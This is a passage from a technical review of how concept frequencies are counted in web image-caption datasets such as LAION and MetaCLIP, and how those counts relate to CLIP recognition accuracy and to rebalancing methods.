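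A text encoder can also replace the language model. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet classes and found 21 million matches. They compared each caption with the name and dictionary definition of its class, and kept the caption only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.82. One of the names for the cougar is "puma", which on the web usually means the sportswear brand. In their example, captions with low similarity to the definition are mostly about the brand, and more are about the animal as similarity rises.

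After this and several clean-up steps, only 822,000 samples remained, about 4 percent of the original matches, and 85 of the 1,000 classes had none. This filtering is far too strict for counting concepts. Shirali and Hardt wanted images with reliable labels, so they chose a high threshold and dropped any caption that matched two classes. A caption that names both a keyboard and a mouse would count toward neither class. When they scored the original captions of ImageNet images, whose labels people had checked, against the right definitions, most scored 0.6 or above, with a long tail of lower scores. A cutoff of 0.82 will therefore reject many captions that do refer to the class.

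The threshold also cannot be reused with another encoder. When Shirali and Hardt repeated the procedure with MPNet, a different text encoder, they chose 0.58 instead of 0.82 and got nearly the same number of samples, 831,000. Anyone counting with this method should set the threshold by reading captions at several levels of similarity, and report the count at more than one threshold.

*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar image set, ReLAIONet, which handles ambiguous names more simply by discarding captions that contain a name shared by two classes, such as "crane". That is reasonable for a test set, where every image needs one correct label, but in a frequency count it would make the bird seem almost absent from the dataset.

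### Adding up a person's names

People and artists are a special case, because the aim is to find every name for one individual, and counting a related concept is always a mistake. For example, pictures of other actors should not count towards Thandiwe Newton.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, counted images of celebrities in LAION-2B by searching captions for their names and then checking the faces in the pictures. They found 172 images for "Thandiwe Newton". Yet Stable Diffusion drew a much better likeness of her than of other people with similar counts. Her resemblance score was 0.26, while her neighbours on the list scored 0.01 and 0.04. Most captions use the spelling "Thandie Newton", which accounted for another 12,177 images, so the first count had found only 1.4 percent of the 12,349 total. Newton went back to the original spelling only in 2021,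 which explains why so few captions had it.

The two spellings have a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the model's text encoder, so the model could apply what it had learned from one to the other. Such a high similarity suggests that two names may belong to the same person, but doesn't prove it, since different people can have names that differ by one letter. Similarity can also miss aliases, because a stage name may look nothing like a legal name. It is better to start with a list of known aliases, such as the alternative names in Wikidata, including former names, stage names and different transliterations. After searching for each one, the researcher should read a sample of its captions and count each image-caption pair once, even if the caption contains two of the names.

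Counting each image-caption pair only once is especially important when one name contains another. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma et al., 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists 81 images for the painter Wilhelm von Kaulbach and 978 for "von Kaulbach". An ordinary search for the shorter name also finds every caption with the longer one, so the total would be 978, not 1,059. Some of those 978 images are probably not Wilhelm's, because Friedrich August von Kaulbach, from the same family, was a well-known portrait painter.

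Searching captions for only an artist's surname can badly overcount their images. Verma and colleagues give 19 images for the artist Gustav Adolf Mossa and 15,850 for "Mossa", and use the second figure to explain why the model imitates his style so well. That would give a fairly obscure Symbolist painter more images than Édouard Manet, who has 14,620 in the same study. Most of the 15,850 are probably of other people, places or things called Mossa. Captions that use only his surname may still be part of the explanation, but the true count could be anywhere between the two figures.

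Merging aliases is the right method for judging whether a model had enough images of one person or one artist's work to imitate them, because a missed name can easily reverse the answer. Verma and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.1 needs about 400 images to imitate a celebrity, and Newton's count is below that with one spelling and far above it with both. Checking every name on a long list by hand is slow, so it is practical to start with the people whose counts are low but whom the model draws well. Most of the celebrities Verma and colleagues found in this group had another name.

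## Checking whether the images show the concept

Even a search for all of a concept's names and synonyms only counts captions, which can mention things the image lacks and omit things it shows. For example, Verma and colleagues show that searching LAION-2B for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, returns pictures both with and without her. Caption counts are therefore likely to be too high for minor public figures and far too low for everyday things such as shoes.

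To check whether images show a concept, Udandarao and colleagues ran a recognition model over every image, which makes sense for thousands of concepts. Verma and colleagues checked only images whose captions contain a particular name, which takes less computation for a few hundred people or artists and allows a more specialised test.

### Tagging every image

Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a model that estimates the probability that an image shows each concept in a list. They gave it their 4,029 concepts, each with a short description written by GPT-4. For example, the description of the least auklet, a small seabird, mentions its black back, white underparts and stubby orange bill. Descriptions should also help with ambiguous names such as "crane", since a picture of a construction crane would not match a description of a long-legged bird well. They preferred RAM++ to CLIP and the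 object detector OWL-v2 because those two models did badly on fine-grained classes in example images.

An image counted as showing a concept if RAM++ gave the concept a probability of at least 0.7. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 let through more images that didn't fit the concept. The stricter threshold also rejects some images that do show it, which Udandarao and colleagues accepted to get fewer false matches.

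The last step is to keep only the pairs found by both the caption search and the image search. In the earlier example of five captions, a search for "street sign" found pairs 1, 2 and 3. Suppose RAM++ finds street signs in images 1, 3 and 5. Both searches found pairs 1 and 3, so the matched frequency is 2. Pair 2 drops out because its image shows a neon sign, and pair 5 because its caption mentions only dogs in the street.

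Matched counts have fewer false matches than either search alone, but they miss more. If the caption search finds 90 percent of the relevant captions and RAM++ finds 70 percent of the relevant images, the matched count includes only about 63 percent of the relevant pairs, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. The loss is probably worst for rare species and aircraft models, which are hard to recognise. A simple check is to run RAM++ on a hundred images known to show the concept. If it finds 70 of them, the true count is probably at least 1.4 times the matched count, since web images tend to be harder to tag than the clean ones in test datasets.

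Tagging LAION-400M took 2,070 hours on one GPU machine, or about 55 images per second. At that speed, LAION-2B would take about 16 months. The LAION-400M dataset took up 9.4 terabytes. A caption index can also be searched for any word later, but tagging a new concept requires another pass over the images.

### Sampling the images for one name

Verma and colleagues counted images of 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 artists. For each person or artist, they did the following:

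1. Collect up to ten reference images and check them by hand.
2. Search the captions for the name and try to download up to 100,000 of the images.
3. Compare each downloaded image with the references, and accept it if it is similar enough to any of them.
4. Multiply the total number of captions by the share of images accepted.

Write N for the number of captions containing the name, n for the number of images downloaded and k for the number accepted. The estimate is:

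estimated count = N × k / n

Suppose 250,000 captions contain a person's name. Of 100,000 images selected from these, 74,000 can be downloaded, and 44,400 of those show the person. That is 44,400 / 74,000 = 60 percent, so an estimated 250,000 × 0.6 = 150,000 of the images with the name in their captions show the person. Dividing by 100,000 instead would treat every dead link as an image without the person and lower the estimate to 111,000.

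Verma and colleagues report that, on average, 74 percent of candidate images could still be downloaded and the concept appeared in about 60 percent of the images whose captions named it.

With 74,000 images, sampling error is under 1,000 pairs either way in this example. Dead links add more uncertainty, because nobody can check what those images showed. The true count would be 111,000 if none of them showed the person and 176,000 if all of them did, though it is unlikely to be near either extreme.

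For names with fewer than 100,000 candidate images, Verma and colleagues count the accepted images without correcting for dead links. At the average rates, a person named in 500 captions would get a count of 222 rather than 300. Their threshold of about 400 images for imitating a celebrity could therefore correspond to as many as 540 in the original data. Dividing each count by the share of images that downloaded would fix this, if the missing images are similar to the rest.

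#### How reliable the comparison is

The reference images for faces came from Google Images. Software chose the largest group of similar faces, which sometimes belonged to the wrong person. For Miguel Bezos, every face it selected was Jeff Bezos's, so the hand check was essential.

Verma and colleagues accepted a face if its cosine similarity to a reference image was above 0.46. On the reference images, average similarity was at least 0.56 for the same person and at most 0.36 for different people, so this threshold separated the two groups perfectly. Small, blurred or half-hidden faces on the web are harder to match, and some probably fall below the threshold.

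Checking for an artist's style took two steps. A CLIP model first removed images that didn't look like artworks, then a model trained on artistic style compared the rest with the artist's known works. This comparison was right 95 percent of the time for classical artists, with a precision of 92.3 percent and a recall of 98.3 percent. It couldn't distinguish Kitagawa Utamaro from Tsukioka Yoshitoshi, whose prints look very similar.

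Those figures imply that about 8 percent of works by other artists pass. This matters little when most of the images are correct, but a lot when few are. If q is the share accepted, r the recall and f the share of wrong images that pass, the corrected share is:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

With r = 0.983 and f = 0.084, an accepted share of 60 percent becomes 57 percent, which hardly changes the count. An accepted share of 10 percent becomes 1.8 percent, so the uncorrected count would be more than five times the corrected one. Ambiguous surnames are the most likely to have this problem.

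#### Images that never name the person

Searching captions for a person's name misses images of that person whose captions leave the name out. To see how common such images are, Verma and colleagues ran face recognition for ten celebrities on 100,000 random images from LAION-2B. They found Abraham Lincoln in 52 images and Kate Middleton in 34, but only one caption in each group named the person.

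A search by name would miss 51 of the 52 images of Lincoln in the sample of 100,000, or 98 percent. Verma and colleagues concluded that searching by name misses little, since 51 is only 0.051 percent of the sample, but the useful comparison is with the 52 images of Lincoln. In an earlier version of their study, they scaled the 51 up to 1.17 million images in the whole dataset, over 16 times the 70,722 they counted by name.

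The real gap is probably smaller. If the counts by name are right, about 42 of the 100,000 random images should both show and name one of the ten celebrities, but the test found only six. For Donald Trump, the count of 362,388 implies about 16 such images. The test found 16 images of Trump, supposedly none with his name in the caption, so it seems to have missed many captions that do give the name. Some of the 52 images identified as Lincoln may also show other bearded men, since about 57,000 of the images contained faces and one false match per 2,000 of those would produce 28 errors. Still, 52 is far more than the three images that Lincoln's count by name implies, so counts by name may be far too low for very famous faces. The problem is worse for everyday objects, and Verma and colleagues say that their approach would fail for phones, shoes or trees.

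### How often captions and images disagree

Udandarao and colleagues also used their tags to compare each whole caption with its image. They called a pair misaligned if no concept was found in both the caption and the image. They then judged by hand whether the caption was irrelevant to the image in 200 random pairs from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Misaligned pairs | Share of all pairs | Share in the hand check |
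|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 557,683 | 16.81% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M, a larger collection of the same kind | 2,143,784 | 17.25% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M, from the photo site Flickr | 5,409,248 | 36.48% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 23,104,076 | 14.34% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 21,996,097 | 5.31% | 7.0% |

Udandarao and colleagues think YFCC-15M has a high mismatch rate because Flickr users often write about the occasion rather than what is in the photo, and because nobody filtered the dataset for caption quality. LAION-400M probably has the lowest rate because of its CLIP filter. LAION-Aesthetics also went through a CLIP filter, yet its rate is nearly three times as high. One possible reason is that attractive pictures more often have titles than descriptions, but it is hard to rule out a measurement problem without checking by hand.

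The hand check agrees with the automatic figures to within sampling error, but that error is large with 200 pairs. For LAION-400M, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 11 percent. The two methods could also reach similar totals while flagging different pairs. The automatic method counts an accurate caption as misaligned if it names only things outside the 4,029 concepts, and it counts a caption for the wrong photo as aligned if the caption mentions a man and the photo shows one.

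Verma and colleagues found the named concept missing from 40 percent of images, but only 5 percent of pairs in LAION-400M are misaligned. The figures differ because the 40 percent is a share of the captions that name one particular person or artist, while the 5 percent is a share of all pairs and counts only those whose caption and image have no concept in common. For example, a photo of a house captioned "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's house in Florida" is aligned because the caption and the image both include a house, but it fails the test for Pfeiffer because she isn't in the photo.

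People named in captions are probably missing from the images more often than objects are, since a writer's name may appear in captions for book covers and a politician's in captions for buildings or protests. The 60 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to guitars or dogs. Multiplying a caption count by 0.95 because 5 percent of pairs are misaligned isn't safe either. Checking a few hundred images for the concept in question is better than making either guess.

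The misalignment score also depends on caption length. A caption with ten nouns has ten chances to match something in the image, so a dataset with long machine-written captions could score close to zero even if several of the things named are missing from the images.

### Images that show several things at once

Two concepts with equal image counts can give a model very different material to learn from. Verma and colleagues counted 706 images of the television personality Cacee Cobb, but she is alone in only 6 of them. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew her badly, although 706 is well above the number of images it usually needs for a recognisable likeness.

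| Person | Images | Alone in the image | Share alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacee Cobb | 706 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Sofia Hellqvist | 1,296 | 67 | 5.2% |
| Charli D'Amelio | 472 | 82 | 17.4% |

Verma and colleagues suggest that the other people in an image make it harder for the model to connect the name with the right face. That seems plausible, since captions rarely match names to faces. But this explanation covered only about 20 percent of the celebrities whom models imitated poorly despite having many images of them, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest. They also found that politicians with fewer than 1,000 images had about twice as many images showing only them as comparable celebrities did, and that models needed fewer images to imitate politicians.

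This seems to conflict with their assumption that every image of a concept contributes equally to learning. To test that assumption, they further trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 randomly chosen images of a politician, repeated this 20 times with different selections, and did the same for four other politicians. The average resemblance scores were between 0.30 and 0.38, with standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.03.

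The small variation doesn't show that the images are equally useful. Random selections of 400 images from the same pool contain roughly the same mix of portraits and group photos, so the results would be similar even if a portrait were ten times as useful as a group photo. A better test would compare 400 portraits with 400 group photos of the same person.

For people, the number of images with only one face is worth reporting alongside the total. Objects have a similar problem, because a tagger such as RAM++ only estimates whether a guitar is present. A close-up of a guitar and a concert stage with a guitar in one corner each add one to the count. An object detector could measure how much of the image an object fills, at least for objects it recognises well.

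### Duplicates

A count of pairs can also be much higher than the number of different images. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimated that roughly 700 million of the dataset's images, about a third, are duplicates. They used the CLIP vectors LAION had published, so they didn't need to download the images and dead links didn't affect the result. They compressed the vectors, searched for each image's nearest neighbours, and marked those that were nearly identical. This took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

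Three versions of the search found 625, 640 and 682 million duplicates, with a precision of 91 or 92 percent. Removing the false matches leaves about 570 to 620 million, or roughly a quarter of the dataset. But Webster and colleagues expect their method to miss some duplicates, so the true share may still be about a third. They measured precision against the uncompressed CLIP vectors, using a threshold they had set by looking at images, so the precision figure mostly reflects how well the compressed search reproduces the full one.

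The total also depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. Udandarao and colleagues used a version of LAION-400M that excluded exact copies, near copies and even images with very similar content. It had about 200 million pairs, about half as many as the full dataset.

The copies are unevenly spread across concepts, so reducing every count by a third would be wrong. Webster and colleagues show one image that occurs more than 5,000 times. That many copies make almost no difference to a concept with a million pairs. But if a concept has 6,000 pairs and 5,001 of them contain the same image, it has at most 1,000 different images. Copies also make a random sample less informative than one with the same number of different images, because they all pass or fail the image check together.

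Whether to count copies depends on the purpose. The number of pairs better measures how much training a concept gets, because the model processes every copy that the developer leaves in. To judge whether the model has seen enough variety to draw the concept in new ways, it is better to count different images. Webster and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced the same image every time they prompted it with the caption of one heavily duplicated picture of Sylvester Stallone, whatever random noise it started from. They also found heavily duplicated images that the model did not copy exactly, so the number of copies only partly explains the copying.

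The best way to count the different images of a concept is to search the captions first and then group the matching pairs by image. Removing duplicates from the whole dataset first can remove every caption that names the concept. Webster and colleagues' procedure groups copies under whichever comes first in the dataset, and copies can have different captions. If the first copy of a press photo is captioned "Royal visit" and the next 40 are captioned "Kate Middleton", keeping only the first would remove all 40 captions that name her.

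## How long the tail is, and whether larger or rebalanced datasets shorten it

A rank-frequency plot is one way to show thousands of concept counts at once. It orders the concepts from most to least frequent and plots each one's count against its rank. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along an axis multiply the value by the same amount. On ordinary axes, a few very common concepts would stretch the vertical scale so far that the rest would lie flat along the bottom.

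If concept frequencies follow a power law, with frequency proportional to 1/rank^s, a log-log plot of frequency against rank is a straight line, and the exponent s measures how steeply it falls. The exponent summarizes the whole distribution in one number, but it is meaningful only if the line is straight. The share of concepts that occur fewer than a given number of times can be reported without assuming a power law. For example, Samuel and colleagues found that about a quarter of ImageNet classes occur fewer than 10,000 times in LAION-2B.

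### An idealised tail and a real one

Suppose a dataset has 22,833 different words, the number Shan and colleagues found in LAION-Aesthetics, and frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The second word then occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth word a hundredth as often. The top 1 percent is 228 words, and their share of all occurrences is:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/228) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/22,833) = 6.01 / 10.61 = 57%

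Small changes in the exponent make a big difference:

| Exponent | Share of the most frequent word | Share of the top 1% | Share of the rarer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3% | 32% | 15% |
| 1 | 9% | 57% | 7% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 79% | 2% |

Real data need not follow any of these curves. *Demystifying CLIP Data* gives match counts for its 500,000 entries, which are words, phrases and titles from Wikipedia and WordNet. The 16,000 entries with more than 20,000 matches each account for 94.5 percent of all matches. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank, they would account for only about 75 percent.

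The curve also bends. The most frequent entry, "of", has 120 million matches, the 20th has 29 million, and the 16,000th has about 20,000. Parashar and colleagues found in the same statistics that over half of the entries have fewer than 50. The exponent is therefore about 0.5 over the first 20 entries, 1.1 from the 20th to the 16,000th, and at least 2.2 from the 16,000th to the middle of the list. A single exponent for all 500,000 entries would describe every part of the curve poorly, and predicting the counts of rare words from an exponent measured on common ones would greatly overestimate them.

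A logarithmic axis also can't show zero, so such a plot omits the 114,000 entries with no matches. Their number is worth stating separately, though it depends heavily on the list. With a list of the 500,000 most frequent terms in the captions themselves, even the rarest term had about 130 matches.

### The same concepts tend to be rare everywhere

Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts they tested have almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of each dataset. This is good evidence of a long tail, but they don't say what count they consider negligible, so the finding can't be compared with a figure that has a stated threshold, such as the 92 percent that Shan and colleagues report.

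They also calculated how closely concept frequencies correlate across four datasets. A correlation of 1 means that the frequencies in one dataset perfectly predict those in another, and 0 means that they don't help predict them.

| | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| CC-12M | | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| YFCC-15M | | | 0.76 |

These are high correlations for datasets with such different origins, but three of them cannot all be right if they cover the same concepts. If CC-3M and CC-12M both correlate with YFCC-15M as strongly as the table shows, they must correlate with each other at about 0.86 or higher, but the table gives 0.79. Rounding can't explain the difference. Perhaps each comparison left out a different set of concepts, such as those with a count of zero in either dataset. I would therefore give little weight to the differences between the six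 figures.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* compares Pearson's correlation coefficient, which uses the concept frequencies themselves, with Spearman's, which uses only their ranks. Pearson's can fail on very lopsided data, even when the frequencies are logged first, because a few extreme values dominate it. Spearman's is safer for checking whether the same concepts are rare in two datasets, but it doesn't show whether each concept has the same share in both, because two datasets can rank concepts identically and have tails of very different lengths.

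Two independent sets of counts exist for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Parashar and colleagues counted captions in LAION-400M and LAION-2B with their synonym search and language-model check. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* uses a simpler search for class names and WordNet synonyms, and excludes some false matches with hand-picked words, such as "truck" for the animal class "ram". Both papers plot the counts on a logarithmic scale instead of listing them, and both show a long tail in each LAION dataset. The two sets of counts correlate strongly for most lists of concepts, with textures the main exception. A simple search therefore seems good enough for finding which classes are rare, even if the individual counts are off.

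The class counts for MetaCLIP, the dataset built in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, are more even than those for LAION but still have a long tail. Parashar and colleagues list the ImageNet classes "tailed frog", "gyromitra" and "poke bonnet" among the entries with fewer than 50 pairs. The comparison with LAION is rough because the counting methods differ. For MetaCLIP, they added up published counts for the class names, which counts a caption twice if it contains two names for the same class. For the other datasets, they searched the captions.

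### A larger crawl adds pairs but barely changes shares

LAION-2B has 5.6 times as many pairs as LAION-400M. If a class makes up the same share of both and has 2,000 captions in LAION-400M, it will have about 11,000 in LAION-2B. A summary that counts classes with fewer than 10,000 captions would therefore show a shorter tail in LAION-2B, even though the class is just as rare relative to the rest of the dataset.

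The increase can matter a lot for the rarest classes. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* reports that 29 ImageNet classes appear fewer than 10 times in YFCC-15M and two don't appear at all. If it made up the same share of captions, a class with 5 captions in YFCC-15M would have about 140 in LAION-400M and 770 in LAION-2B. The share may differ, though, because YFCC-15M comes from Flickr, where people post different things than on the web as a whole.

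*Demystifying CLIP Data* allows a better test because its two pools of captions both come from Common Crawl and went through the same matching. The first has 1.6 billion pairs from 15 snapshots, and the second has 10.7 billion from 90. In the first pool, entries with fewer than 20,000 matches account for about 6 percent of all matches. If every entry's count had grown in proportion to the pool, the cutoff for the same 6 percent would be 134,000 in the second. The actual cutoff was 170,000, so crawling more of the web did not increase the tail's share and may have reduced it slightly.

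### What a cap can and cannot do

MetaCLIP uses the same cap as OpenAI's CLIP data, 20,000 pairs per query, and treats each of the 500,000 entries as a query. For an entry with c matching pairs, it selects each pair with probability 20,000/c, or 1 if c is 20,000 or less. A pair stays in the dataset if it is selected for at least one entry.

In the smaller pool, "Tokyo" has 713,000 matches, and each matching pair has a 2.8 percent chance of being selected for that word. "Bandages" has 12,000 matches, and all of those pairs are selected. A pair whose caption mentions both words is therefore certain to stay.

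The cap reduces the 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million and the average number of pairs per entry from 11,200 to about 1,200, the figure Parashar and colleagues give. But the cap can only remove pairs, so more than half of the entries still have fewer than 50, as they did before.

It also trims the head less than its name suggests. *Demystifying CLIP Data* states that only 20,000 of the 54 million captions containing "photo" remain. Under the paper's own rule, the number must be higher, because a caption with both "photo" and a rare word is kept for the rare word. Captions in the pool match 3.5 entries on average, so 400 million of them should have around 1.4 billion matches. Entries below the cap account for at most about 300 million of those, so the 16,000 frequent entries average nearly 70,000 pairs each, more than three times the cap. The average over all entries is closer to 2,800 than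 1,200.

Even if the cap held exactly, it would balance queries rather than concepts. Parashar and colleagues point out that "sneaker" and "running shoes" are separate queries, so one kind of shoe can fill two quotas. Capitalization has the same effect, since "image" and "Image" are separate entries. Pictures selected for one query also show other concepts. Those selected for "keyboard" often include a mouse and a computer, which become more common without counting toward their own quotas.

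Other concepts have no quota. MetaCLIP's list includes only 1 of the 200 bird names in the CUB test dataset and none of the 196 car models in a similar test. The cap can therefore exclude a caption about a rare warbler unless the caption also contains an uncommon entry from the list.

Even so, rebalancing improves accuracy on birds. *Demystifying CLIP Data* trained the same small CLIP model on four versions of the data, using 12.8 billion pairs each time, including repeats. In the table below, the third and fourth columns are calculated for a rare concept with 1,000 pairs in the smaller pool, assuming that its count grows in proportion to the pool and that the cap removes none of its pairs. The last two columns are measured zero-shot accuracies.

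| Training data | Cap | Pairs for the rare concept | Times the model sees the concept | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion pairs, the whole smaller pool | None | 1,000 | 8,000 | 50.8% | 77.0% |
| 400 million from the smaller pool | 20,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 63.4% | 70.7% |
| 2.5 billion from the larger pool | 170,000 | 6,700 | 34,000 | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| 1 billion from the larger pool | 20,000 | 6,700 | 86,000 | 71.4% | 73.0% |

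From the first row to the second, the rare concept gains no new pairs, but its share quadruples because the cap removes other pairs. The model therefore trains on each of the concept's pictures 32 times instead of 8, and accuracy on birds rises by 12.6 points. From the second row to the third, the concept has nearly seven times as many pairs but about the same share, and accuracy rises by another 4.4 points. Both a larger share and a larger count seem to help, and on this test the larger share helped more.

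The 20,000 cap lowers accuracy on cars by 6.3 points, but accuracy recovers with a looser cap. Captions about cars probably consist largely of words that are common on the web, so a tight cap removes many of these captions, including those about uncommon car models.

Rarity may not fully explain the gain on birds, because the cap also improves the captions. Many captions containing "photo" are like "untitled photo", and the cap removes most of them. Annotators rated how well the text described the image in 100 random pairs from each version, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.72 without the cap and 4.41 with it. Cleaner captions would help with common concepts as well as rare ones.

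### Repeating rare pairs

A newer approach gives the model more of the tail by showing it the same pairs more often. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, group images by visual similarity into 50,000 clusters, so they don't need a list of concepts. In DataComp, another large web dataset, some clusters have over a million images and others fewer than a thousand. The number of samples drawn from cluster i in each pass through the data is:

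S_i = T × c_i^α / (c_1^α + c_2^α + … + c_N^α)

Here c_i is the cluster's size, N is the number of clusters, T is the total number of samples wanted, and α controls how much of the original imbalance remains. With α = 1, this is ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0, every cluster contributes equally. The researchers set α to 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another contributes only about four times as many samples. Small clusters contribute more samples than they have images, so some images repeat.

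They tested the method on Let It Wag!, a set of 130,000 test images that Udandarao and colleagues collected for the 290 concepts they found least often across their datasets, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. For models trained on LAION-400M, accuracy was 42.1 percent with the method and 31.9 percent with a fixed random half of the data. On a filtered part of DataComp, the same comparison gave 46.5 and 35.5 percent. The gains on ImageNet were about half as large, at 5.2 and 4.7 points.

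Part of the improvement comes from drawing a new sample in each pass, which lets the model see more of the data, but on DataComp most of it came from the rebalancing. Resizing the clusters while keeping the sample fixed raised accuracy on the rare concepts by 8.2 points, whereas drawing a new random half in each pass raised it by only 0.7 points.

In a much shorter training run, making all clusters equal scored 19.5 percent on Let It Wag!, compared with 20.2 percent for α = 0.2. That difference is too small to settle which is better, but both clearly beat random sampling, which scored 13.4 percent.

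Rebalancing by cluster can make some rare concepts even rarer. Every image in a cluster has the same chance of selection, so shrinking a huge cluster of car photographs removes images of uncommon models at the same rate as images of common ones. This may be why accuracy on car models fell from 83.7 to 74.7 percent on DataComp, while accuracy on birds rose from 50.7 to 65.2 percent. Recounting the rare concepts of interest after rebalancing is worthwhile, since more even clusters don't guarantee more pairs for each concept.

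Liang and colleagues also use Let It Wag! to compare fully trained models of the same size. The model trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs scored 46.5 percent, and the one trained on LAION-400M scored 39.1 percent. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 37.9 percent even though its training data had the same 20,000 cap as MetaCLIP's, so the cap can't be the only reason for MetaCLIP's lead. The choice of web pages probably matters too. A model trained on LAION-400M with Liang and colleagues' own sampling scored 45.5 percent, using about 3 percent of the standard model's computing time.

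These tests all measure recognition, but developers of image generators have also started to rebalance by cluster. Meituan's *LongCat-Next* (2026), a model that handles text, images and audio, has a separate training stage for this rebalancing, between the initial training on images and the final fine-tuning.

### Collecting new pairs for rare concepts

Repeating a rare concept's images trains the model on them more often but adds no new ones. Selecting images from an existing dataset has the same limit. Parashar and colleagues retrieved up to 500 images per class from LAION-400M and trained a small classifier on them to improve recognition. Averaged over nine test datasets, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the rarest fifth of classes and 6.8 points on the rest.

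Filling the tail requires new image-caption pairs. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes EntityNet, a dataset of 32.7 million images collected with a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and how they relate. Collection can then start from a list of species instead of from whatever is most common on the web. The table compares a CLIP model trained on EntityNet with one of the same design trained on DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion images.

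| Test | EntityNet | DataComp-1B |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 birds) | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| iNaturalist 2021 (10,000 species) | 26.1% | 12.6% |
| ImageNet, 410 classes of living things | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet, 590 other classes | 57.9% | 69.1% |

EntityNet doubles the accuracy on iNaturalist with about 2.3% of the images and less than 5% of the computation, but it scores 11 points lower on ImageNet's other classes. For a developer who knows which rare concepts matter, collecting image-caption pairs for them looks far more efficient than crawling more of the web.

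## How frequency relates to recognition accuracy

On average, CLIP models recognise common concepts better than rare ones. The main evidence comes from Udandarao and colleagues, who compared concepts' matched frequencies with the performance of ten CLIP models. But accuracy on individual concepts varies widely around the average, and frequency may not be the only reason that rare ones do worse.

### The log-linear trend

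Of the ten models, two were trained on CC-3M, two on CC-12M, three on YFCC-15M and three on LAION-400M. Udandarao and colleagues tested them on 17 classification tasks, ranging from everyday objects to aircraft models, textures and satellite images. They also used two retrieval tasks, in which a model finds the photo for a given caption or the caption for a given photo. Their main measure for retrieval was Recall@10, the share of searches with the right item in the top ten results.

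They sorted the concepts into bins by matched frequency, averaged performance within each bin, and dropped bins with very few concepts. With frequency on a logarithmic axis, the averages lie close to a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × log10(frequency)

Here a is the accuracy for a concept with one image-caption pair, and b is the points gained with each tenfold rise in frequency. The pattern held for all ten models, both kinds of task and three ways of wording the prompts. It also held when frequency was counted from captions alone or images alone, and for four more models trained with modified versions of the CLIP method.

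The table gives average classification accuracy in percent for one network design, ViT-B-16, trained on each dataset. The last column is the slope b of a straight line fitted to the four bins from 1 to 10,000 pairs, with each bin placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale.

| Training data | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
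| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.8 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.2 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.0 |

For LAION-400M, the fitted line is accuracy = 48.3 + 6.0 × log10(frequency). It gives 60.3 percent for a concept with 100 pairs, 66.3 percent for 1,000 and 72.3 percent for 10,000. The first 6-point gain takes 900 extra pairs, and the next takes 9,000. Udandarao and colleagues use "exponentially more data" to mean that equal gains in accuracy require multiplying the data by the same factor each time. Doubling a concept's pairs adds only 1.8 points. If the line continued far beyond the last bin, 90 percent accuracy would take about 9 million pairs, or more than 2 percent of the entire dataset.

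Accuracy on concepts with the same number of pairs varies widely between training datasets. Concepts with 100 to 1,000 pairs average 27.5 percent accuracy with CC-3M and 61.3 percent with LAION-400M, even though that many pairs is a much smaller share of LAION-400M. The model presumably learns a lot about rare concepts from pairs about other things. A line fitted to one dataset therefore can't predict accuracy for a model trained on another.

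Concepts with a count of zero average 51.8 percent accuracy with LAION-400M, almost the same as concepts with 1 to 10 pairs. The search probably missed some concepts that do appear in the data, since matched counts are strict. Others may be easy to guess from their names or by ruling out the alternatives.

The line is also only a rough fit for the LAION-400M models. All three gain about 9 points between the last two bins, but only about 4 to 5 points at each earlier step. A larger network is more accurate, but its accuracy depends on frequency almost as much. ViT-L-14 scores about 12 points higher than the smaller ViT-B-32 in every bin from 1 pair upward, while the slope falls only from 6.1 to 5.9. Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects the slope, and they have no theory of why the trend is logarithmic.

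### Similar test images and synthetic data

Common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, and this resemblance could be the real cause of the higher accuracy. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on deduplicated LAION data from which the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests had been removed, leaving 150 million. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the log-linear trend remained.

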